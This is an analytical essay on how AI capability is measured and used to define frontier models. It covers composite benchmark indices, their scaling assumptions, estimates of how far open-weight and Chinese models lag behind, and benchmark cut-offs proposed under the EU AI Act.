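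Weights determine how much a gain on one test offsets a loss on another. On this index, one percentage point gained on Terminal-Bench-Science makes up for three lost on GDP.pdf, and a model that is very poor at physics can make up for it with office work. A percentage point also counts the same everywhere on the scale, so going from 98% to 99% adds as much as going from 50% to 51%. On Epoch's curve, the step from 98% to 99% is much larger. If every leading model scores 95% on a test, that test adds the same amount to each total and doesn't affect their order, whatever its weight.

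A model's score on AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index, depends partly on how its work compares with other models' work. Artificial Analysis has AI judges make these comparisons, then combines their verdicts with results on fixed checks to produce an Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1,000. It converts the rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, which gives GPT-5.5 at medium effort a score of 25%.

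Artificial Analysis changed the category weights in June, September and October 2026. The June change deliberately put more emphasis on agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools. This emphasis is reasonable, but it reflects a preference. The weights in Artificial Analysis' profession-specific indices have a firmer basis. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often the profession's real tasks require it. The index for finance and accounting, for example, gives 30% to agentic knowledge work. Weighting a general "intelligence" index this way would require first deciding whose work to count.

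Epoch's index has weights too, although nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Their benchmarks also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, which favours models that are good at those.

### Recent standings

| Index | Date or version | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164, GPT-5.6 Sol 162 |
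| Epoch Capabilities Index | 11 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 174 (a record) |
| Intelligence Index | version 4.1, 16 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 60, Claude Opus 4.8 56, GPT-5.5 55 |
| Intelligence Index | version 4.3, 9 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 53, Claude Fable 5.1 53 |

The November record comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and the June figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The leading score on the Intelligence Index fell from 60 to 53 over the summer because the tests got harder. On version 5, Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 57 at its highest effort setting and 43 at its lowest. Scores from this index therefore need to be reported with the version and effort setting.

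A single total also hides a model's strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the September ECI figures by field. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, which means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with an overall score of 170. In software engineering it scored 164, while Fable 5.1 scored 167. Fable 5.1 was therefore the better choice for writing software, although it ranked second overall.

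Ho and colleagues found similar profiles in their own data. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Still, with only one number per model, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

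### Whether the steps are equal

Epoch describes the scale as linear in its notes on the index, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) disputes this in an August essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. Someone who gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. He thinks the same problem affects every index built from such scores.

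Lewis traces the size of each step on the ECI to the S-shaped logistic curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 95% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, the first improvement is worth 1 unit and the second is worth 1.9, nearly twice as much. If scores instead rose in a straight line with capability, the improvements would be 23 and 22 points, and progress would be steady. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that flattens at both ends, and Lewis notes that it fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve, with the two accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

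Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem on its own, because any sensible curve gives similar overall results. He is more worried that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. The fitting method can distinguish better models from sharper benchmarks only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

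Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models arrived. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. Testing reasoning models mainly on reasoning could have produced some of the acceleration. He concedes that his evidence is far from conclusive and would also fit a real speed-up. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

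The choice of measure can have an even larger effect on how big an advance appears. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Lewis cites time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability rises in proportion to minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. But the increase is only 1.3 doublings, and Epoch estimated at the launch of its index that each doubling was worth about 5 ECI points, so the same update would add six or seven points on the ECI.

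A scale can have equal steps in one sense. If every benchmark had the same slope, one more unit of capability would multiply the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every test, just as a given lead in Arena ratings means the same odds of winning against any opponent. Lewis accepts this, but says the steps would be equal in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which isn't the same as being good at what the questions are about. If we drop the assumption of a common curve, we can still rank models but can't tell how far apart they are.

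### What survives the objection

Many uses of an index depend only on how it ranks models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Stretching or squeezing the scale wouldn't change that result, because the models would stay in the same order. It also wouldn't change which models reach a threshold set at GPT-5's level, which is 150 on the ECI.

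The ranking is less secure when models have taken different tests. Suppose Cedar scores 97% on an easy test and 60% on a hard one, Ash scores 90% on the easy test, and Birch scores 40% on the hard test. The two tests have the same slope. On the logistic curve, Ash is 1.3 units below Cedar and Birch is 0.8 below, so Birch ranks higher. On a straight line, Ash is 7 points below Cedar and Birch is 20 below, so Ash ranks higher. Lewis's objection therefore applies to some rankings too, when two models are close and share few benchmarks.

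Claims about the distance between models are harder to defend. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174, 8 points above Astra's 166. Epoch puts the recent trend at 14 points a year, so this release represents about seven months of progress only if a point at 170 reflects the same gain in capability as a point at 145. A rule that admitted every model within five points of the leader would have the same weakness, because five points might be a small gap in capability at one time and a large one at another. Very unequal gaps are safer to compare. Lewis allows that people can roughly order differences they can't measure, and the distance from GPT-4 to Astra is clearly greater than the distance from Fable 5.1 to Astra.

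### Putting human experts on the scale

A score of 150 would be more useful if it corresponded to something people can do. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make this connection by treating groups of people as models and adding their scores from published studies to Ho and colleagues' data. GPT-5 has a capability of 2.81 on the Lab's version of the scale.

| Group | Estimated capability | Nearby model |
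|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus, slightly higher |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, equal |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | GPT-5, slightly lower |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

The table's data don't support treating "domain expert" as a criterion in Glaser's sense. Most groups have two to four scores each. The top performers' level is based on a mathematics result from a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist and the top player's score on GeoBench. One of the two figures for committees of experts is the rate at which experts agreed with one another, not a test score. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, two groups of experts scored 81% and 70%, while highly skilled people from other fields scored 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

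The order of the human groups also depends on which benchmarks are included. The lab left out 8 of the 38, mostly tests of common sense, which people find easy and AI models have found hard. When it put them back, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalists and the domain experts. The scale measures difficulty for AI models, so ordinary people were rated highly for doing things that models struggled with. The lab acknowledges this and suspects that missing data made it worse, because nobody had given the hardest tests to average people. But it chose benchmarks on which difficulty for humans roughly tracks difficulty for AI, so the sensible order of the groups is only weak evidence that the scale suits people.

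One reader of the lab's post objected that average people, generalists and experts all still have jobs, so models can't have overtaken them in any ordinary sense. The lab replied that it claims only that models match experts' accuracy on particular closed-ended tests. On that reading, "domain expert level" is just the score that one group of people got, like Arizona's "9.0 grade-equivalent units". The lab's forecast that models will reach the top performers' level by October 2027 requires a stronger assumption, that the scale's units are equal, because it extends a straight line across nearly two of them.

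In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reset the ratings on a single test, GDPval-AA, which covers professional tasks, so that human experts' work was rated 1,000. The panel of AI judges would be expected to prefer the work of a model rated above 1,000 to the experts' work more than half the time. By October the company had replaced the experts as the reference point with an AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, fixed at 1,600, and version 5.0 of the index dropped the test.

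## Definitions that measure distance from the best model

Two definitions of a frontier model set the cut-off by time. Both include models that are up to a year behind the leader.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit funded by its member companies' fees, defines frontier models to decide who may join. A general-purpose model qualifies if it outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use either a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition broader than "current state of the art" to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

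Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors with access to confidential information check the safety and security claims of frontier developers. To identify those developers, they define the frontier as general-purpose models and systems (models together with the software around them) that are at most a year behind the best available, judged by a wide range of benchmarks of general ability. They regard their definition as similar to the Forum's, except that it includes systems.

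Both rules compare a model's score with the best score any model had reached twelve months earlier. The Forum's rule requires the model to beat that score, while the other rule, on its natural reading, only requires the model to match it. The difference occasionally matters. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the composite index from the previous section, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 both score 147.10. By this measure, Grok 4 stopped meeting the Forum's rule in April 2026, when o3 had been out for a year. It still met the other rule until August, when GPT-5's higher score turned a year old.

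### What the definitions leave open

Neither definition lists benchmarks, and whether a model meets either one can depend on which benchmarks are used. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it scored 41.7% on rewriting software in another programming language, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. On a set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 95.7%, a difference within the margin of error. Judging whether GLM-5.2 "outperforms" Opus 4.8 requires deciding how to combine such results, or whether a model must win on every test. The "or" in the Forum's definition adds another choice, since a model might lead on dangerous capabilities and trail on everything else.

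"Widely deployed" is just as open to interpretation. The Forum's definition sets no minimum number of users or customers, and it doesn't make clear whether a preview or a version available only to some customers counts. A model that its developer keeps for internal use never begins the twelve months of deployment that the definition requires, so it can't raise the threshold for other developers' models, however good it is.

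Someone also has to apply the definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require a firm to provide evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Representatives of existing members form the Forum's operating board, so companies that already hold the label oversee the body that grants it to others. This is normal for a membership organization, though it would be unusual for a regulator. Brundage and colleagues don't say who should decide which models meet their definition. They defend it as suitable at least for exploratory research and policy discussions.

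### One week in December

We can apply the Forum's rule to real models by using the scores Epoch AI published in the summer of 2026 and assuming that "widely deployed" means "released". On 4 December 2026, the highest-scoring model that has been out for a year is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.43. A week later, GPT-5.2 Pro has also been out for a year, and the threshold rises to 154.72.

| Model | Released | ECI | Epoch's interval | Frontier on 4 December? | Frontier on 11 December? |
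|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 154.89 | 152.2–162.8 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.72 | 152.2–161.4 | yes | yes |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 154.57 | 151.1–162.4 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 153.75 | 151.2–160.3 | yes | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.43 | 150.9–160.4 | yes | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 153.41 | 150.3–160.2 | no | no |

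GPT-5.2 loses the frontier label although the model has not changed. Meta's Muse Spark also loses it, at only eight months old. Gemini 3 Pro counts as frontier on 4 December even though it sets the threshold, because the rule compares a model only with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misses the threshold by 0.02 points.

The threshold rises by 1.29 points, while the interval around GPT-5.2's score is about nine points wide. These figures are not enough to conclude with confidence that GPT-5.2 Pro is better than Muse Spark.

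The scores also change between editions of the index. In Epoch AI's late May edition, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.19 and Muse Spark scored 155.11, so Muse Spark would keep its status on 11 December. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell by 1.4 points between the two editions, more than the whole December step.

An assessor could also change the result without changing the scores. If GPT-5.2 Pro didn't count as widely deployed, the best year-old model on 11 December would be GPT-5.2, and both it and Muse Spark would still qualify. A more lenient rule could remove a model only when the threshold is significantly above its score. GPT-5.2 would then probably continue to qualify for some time, but so would every other model within a few points of the threshold.

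### If progress slows down

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in any cut-off that depends on time. They write that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope, while a speed-up would leave many.

Epoch's figures show the speed-up. On 16 June 2026 the bar was 147.1, o3's score, and the best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.3. About thirty models from nine developers fell between the two, including GPT-5.4 mini, a small version of a model that OpenAI had already replaced. Sexton's list of frontier models from the month before had seven models.

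If the leaders had gained only three points in the preceding year, the bar would have been 158.3, and only GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 would have cleared it. The paper describes this effect. But the calculation holds the other developers' scores fixed, and if the leaders slow down, the others have time to catch up.

The difference between the two rules is clear when progress stops completely. Suppose Ash sets a record of 170 and no model ever beats it. Two years later, Birch also reaches 170, and Cedar reaches 169.

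- Under "outperforms", Ash is the only frontier model when Birch appears, since Birch merely equals a model that is more than a year old. Once Birch is a year old as well, Ash no longer outperforms it, and there are no frontier models at all.
- Under "no more than a year behind", Ash and Birch both count, because neither is behind anything. Cedar doesn't, since Ash passed its score two years ago. Any number of later models can join by reaching 170.

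The paper's claim is therefore right about the Forum's wording, under which a long halt leaves one model or none in the category. Under the paper's own wording, the claim holds at first, while the followers are still behind, but fails as they catch up. If the assessor also allowed for measurement error, Cedar would probably qualify, and the category could end up larger than before the halt.

Scores can stop rising while capability continues to improve. All five models in CAISI's July table scored between 95% and 100% on each of its three mathematics tests. A suite of such tests would show no progress even if the models had learned to do more.

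### Lag in months

Comparing a model with past leaders can also show how many months behind it is. We find the date when the best available model first passed that model's score and count the months since then. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026 with an ECI score of 152.72. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on 18 November 2025, so GLM-5.2 was seven months behind at release.

A model's lag grows by a month every month until its developer releases something better. When the lag reaches twelve months, the model no longer meets either definition. GLM-5.2 therefore counted as a frontier model for five months, until 18 November 2026. A developer stays in scope continuously if its lag at release plus the time until its next release is no more than twelve months. A developer whose models lag by seven months at release would stay in scope by releasing one every five months, but not every six.

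For a group of developers, analysts use the group's best model at each date. They most often measure Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These groups overlap heavily but not completely. For example, customers can only use Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch's summer table at 153.19, through Alibaba's servers.

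Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average gap in scores was eight points. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in cyber capabilities alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind on a suite covering five fields. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

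These estimates cover different models and dates. It is easier to see where they disagree if we hold the model fixed.

| How GLM-5.2 was placed | Comparison model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | up to 2 months |
| Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber benchmarks (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
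| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| ECI, comparing scores directly | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they cover different subjects. GLM-5.2 was further behind overall than in cyber security, where it lagged less on short tasks than on long ones. Each of AISI's short tasks tests a particular skill, such as reverse engineering. Its simulated attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer lag there as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test about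 assembling IKEA furniture.

The measured lag also depends on the statistical rule. Epoch repeatedly resamples its benchmark results and refits the index, and it treats an open model as having caught up with a former leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. Under this lenient rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six when Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher. The eight-point gap suggests a similar lag of about seven months, at the recent trend of 14 points a year.

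The largest disagreements are over which tests to trust. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models two months older, according to CAISI. DeepSeek itself acknowledged a lag of roughly three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points (74% to 81%) on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of software repair, and by 34 points (44% to 78%) on CAISI's unpublished software test.

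A single comparison like this can't separate the effect of familiarity with the public test from that of the private test's greater difficulty. But *How far behind are open models*, which analyzed two separate sets of benchmarks, also found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models, by almost a factor of two. Epoch expects its own figure to be too low, partly for this reason and partly because closed developers don't always release their best models.

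Other errors can make the lag look larger than it is. People who test open models privately often run them through outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version. CAISI guarded against this by running the models on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

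For general capability in mid-2026, a lag of six to eight months seems a better estimate than four. CAISI's tests and a direct reading of Epoch's scores both support this, while the shorter figures depend on a generous definition of catching up or on more familiar tests. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raises the possibility of a nine-month gap. On any of these figures, the leading Chinese and open-weight models qualify as frontier models when they come out, but they keep the label for more than eight months if the lag is 3.4 months and for only three if it is nine.

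A gap measured in benchmark scores can give a very different impression from one measured in months. In October 2026 a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst concluded that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The 3% is the difference between two models on one test. It can't be converted into months without knowing when American models first reached 81.1, and it doesn't contradict a lag of half a year.

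### What people do with a lag

AISI uses the lag as an estimate of preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities in a model whose safeguards they can remove. The estimate assumes that open models will take as long to reach the next level as they took to reach the last. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber capability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

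In American politics, the lag is used to argue about how fast AI development should go. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing a race shapes opinion more than the measurements do, and that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind. Measuring the lag can't settle how large a lead would be enough, because it doesn't show what either side's models can do.

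### The case for a moving line

Brundage and colleagues chose capability over inputs, such as computing power or research spending, because capability is more directly related to risk. Inputs are only a proxy for capability and can become outdated. Early rules relied on the computing power used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, a later stage, and on giving models more computing power when they answer.

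In Epoch's table, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.7 and Grok 4 scores 147.1, although Epoch estimates that V4 Pro took about a fiftieth of the training computation. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Grok 4 is nine months older, but the estimated ratio would have to be off by a factor of more than about fifty for training computation to rank these two models in the right order.

A threshold that moves with the best model also stays near the leaders without anyone revising a number, which suits the word "frontier". There is a safety argument, too, for letting older models drop out. Brundage and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, people understand the newest and most capable systems least. By the time a model is a year behind, users and researchers have had time to find its faults.

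### The objections and the authors' replies

A company that has to plan for audits wants to know whether its next model will need one. Brundage and colleagues accept that thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are often more predictable and easier to administer, and think this helps explain why regulators prefer them. But they argue that a relative definition at least keeps attention on what systems can do, and that any rule written into law should be easy to change.

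The objection is weaker for models that already exist. The bar follows the record score with a year's delay, so its level for the next twelve months is already known, unless models are rescored. On Epoch's summer figures, it will rise to 155.9 on 5 February 2027, 157.9 on 5 March and 161.3 on 23 April. Anthropic can work out today that Claude Fable 5, at 161.0, will lose its status on 23 April, before it is a year old. The bar rises often, though. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

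The objection stands for a model still in development. If training and testing will take eighteen months, the threshold at launch will depend on what competitors release in the next six months, but the company would know its own computing budget long before then.

Any threshold will cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions, but they still expect some imprecision. They also worry that small start-ups that can't afford even a basic audit might give up on a product.

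The definition could also miss a model that is dangerous in one field but mediocre in general. Systems trained on particular kinds of data, for example, might do badly on general benchmarks and so fall outside it. The paper suggests that such systems could still be candidates for auditing, and that a rule could have one cut-off for general capability and others for specific risks, with any one of them sufficient.

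That would repair the gap, but the added cut-offs would need a basis other than distance from the best model. If a cut-off for cyber attacks also moved with the best model, systems would leave its scope as others improved, while remaining just as useful to an attacker. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the attack "The Last Ones", far behind the leading American models' 28.5. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

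## A proposed benchmark cut-off for the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a comparison with the best models to help define which general-purpose models are ones "with systemic risk". Companies that provide these models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the dangers they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is norm-referenced and vaguer than the two twelve-month definitions, because it gives neither a lag nor a number of models. Read strictly, it covers only models that equal the leader, but it could also be read to cover a leading group, and someone would then have to decide where that group ends.

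The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission does not interpret the definition as a "fixed level of capabilities" and expects the level to change as models improve. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission enforces the Act's rules for these models and will follow its own interpretation.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object to tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when a leading model causes it. An older model used in thousands of hiring systems could do more harm than a better one that few people use. The objection seems right, and no benchmark cut-off can meet it, because a test score doesn't measure how many people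 depend on a model.

### What the Act does with benchmarks

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model can enter the class in two ways. Assessors may establish that it has high-impact capabilities, using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission may designate it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities.

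Article 51 requires the Commission to update the computing threshold, and to add benchmarks, when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission would do so through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that a law empowers it to make. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that benchmarks should supplement the threshold and be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risk.

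Without such a delegated act, only computing thresholds oblige a provider to notify the Commission, according to the guidelines. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that it does not expect notifications for models below 10^25 operations unless it has designated them. A model trained with less compute could therefore rank first on every leaderboard and stay outside the systemic-risk class until the Commission acted. A provider above the threshold, however, can use benchmark results to argue that its model does not belong in the class.

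### Contesting the label with benchmark results

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. Developers allocate computing power before they start training, so the deadline can fall before the model exists. The provider may send arguments with the notification, for example that the model does not match the most advanced ones.

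The European Commission asks for benchmark results to support that argument. If the model is unfinished, the provider can submit forecasts, for example from scaling analyses, which extrapolate from how performance grows with the size of a training run. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else relevant to capability, such as the number of parameters, the training data and the tools the model will use.

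The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which can work against the provider. Suppose the best models score 82% on some benchmark when a company notifies the Commission, and the company expects its own model to score 78% nine months later. The two scores are close, but if the best models have reached 92% by then, the company's model will be well behind. The company can send new information later, and the Commission has said it may take it into account.

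Several other rules favour caution:

- The provider has to supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
- The Commission considers how far the model exceeds the computing threshold, so a model trained with ten times the threshold has a harder case than one just above it.
- Safeguards do not count. A model that can help an attacker keeps the label even if its developer has trained it to refuse.
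- The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the arguments, they end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The guidelines don't specify a benchmark or a cut-off score. The law firm DLA Piper describes the criteria for a successful challenge as qualitative and discretionary. A provider whose model trails the leaders by five points on one benchmark and matches them on another can't tell from the guidelines whether its challenge will succeed.

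*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission has to weigh criteria in an annex, including the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, and how independently the model can act. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

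Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's FAQ explains designation but doesn't name a designated model, so it doesn't show whether the Commission has designated one because of its capabilities.

### Turning the definition into a number

In 2024 and 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, gathered fifteen outside experts to study how officials might apply these provisions. One of the resulting papers, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes a benchmark cut-off. The proposal is not the Commission's position, and the editors warn readers to treat the study as its authors' opinion. The paper leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under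 Article 51.

They begin with rules for choosing benchmarks. Each one should be widely accepted, as more than 100 citations might indicate. It should measure general ability or add a skill that the other benchmarks miss. Developers should be able to download and run it themselves. As a rough guide, they suggest that a benchmark is too demanding if it costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days' work. A benchmark becomes too easy when the three best models come within one percentage point of the maximum score.

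That last rule is lenient. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the three best scores in the study's data are 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, so HumanEval passes, even though the authors think it plausible that the test no longer separates the leading models. Akhtar and colleagues' definition of saturation, based on how tightly the top scores cluster, is better suited to finding such cases.

The authors propose six benchmarks. Four consist of questions or short problems:

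- MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour.
- MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval has the programming tasks.

The other two are smaller versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which models work as agents to repair software or build machine-learning systems over many steps. The worked example uses only the first four, so it does not measure this kind of ability.

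### From four scores to one

Hobbhahn and colleagues ran 33 models on the four benchmarks and estimated a few missing results. They then combined the scores using principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many measurements in a few numbers.

First, they standardised each benchmark's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by a measure of their spread. This stops a benchmark from dominating the result merely because its scores vary more.

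Each model is a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. The points form a stretched cloud, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. A model's position along that direction is its score, which the paper interprets as general capability.

This score accounts for 69% of the variation in the data, and the next two components account for 18% and 6%. The score therefore doesn't capture much of what distinguishes the models, including whether a model is better at mathematics or at programming.

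After simplification, the method comes down to a formula that anyone can use, with each benchmark score written as a fraction:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest coefficient, but it isn't much more important than the other three benchmarks. Before the conversion back to ordinary scores, each benchmark contributes between 23% and 26% of the total. The coefficients differ because scores are more spread out on some benchmarks than on others. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points on GPQA-diamond and 24 on HumanEval, and a rise of one standard deviation on either benchmark adds about 0.5 to the total.

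The constant, −5.25, sets the average score of the 33 models at zero. The score is therefore relative to those models, even before anyone chooses a cut-off. A different set of models would have different averages and spreads, and so would give a different formula.

### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

The formula only ranks models, so the authors identify the most advanced ones by comparing them with a reference model, which the regulator would choose as a borderline case. For the illustration, the authors picked OpenAI's GPT-4o, a choice they called arbitrary, and used its score of 0.99 as the cut-off. The November 2024 version of Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral AI, scored just below it.

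| Benchmark | Coefficient | GPT-4o | Adds | Mistral Large | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 73.5% | 1.911 | 69.7% | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 43.9% | 1.436 | 41.9% | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 47.6% | 1.095 | 55.6% | 1.279 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90.2% | 1.786 | 86.6% | 1.715 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 0.93 |

The study's own totals are 0.993 and 0.942. The small difference comes from rounding in the printed coefficients.

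Mistral Large falls short of the cut-off by 0.051. Dividing that by 3.27 gives 0.0156, so it would need about 1.6 percentage points more on GPQA-diamond. The benchmark has 198 questions, so Mistral Large would need four more correct answers, and three would leave it just short. On this evidence, it would be hard to justify requiring one company to assess systemic risks but not the other.

Mistral Large also scores eight points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics, but it misses the cut-off because it scores somewhat lower in the other three subjects. The formula lets a higher score in one subject offset a lower score in another, with weights derived from the spread of scores among the 33 models. Those weights don't depend on whether mathematics or programming matters more to systemic risk.

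The authors also offer a simpler version, a plain average of the four scores, which they think would lose very little. GPT-4o averages 63.8% and Mistral Large 63.5%. The average puts the same models on each side of the line as the full formula does, and it is much easier to explain. It therefore seems preferable for a rule that companies have to follow.

### Choosing the reference model

The choice of reference matters far more than the choice between the two formulas.

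| Reference model | Cut-off | Models at or above it, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.78 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | 10 |

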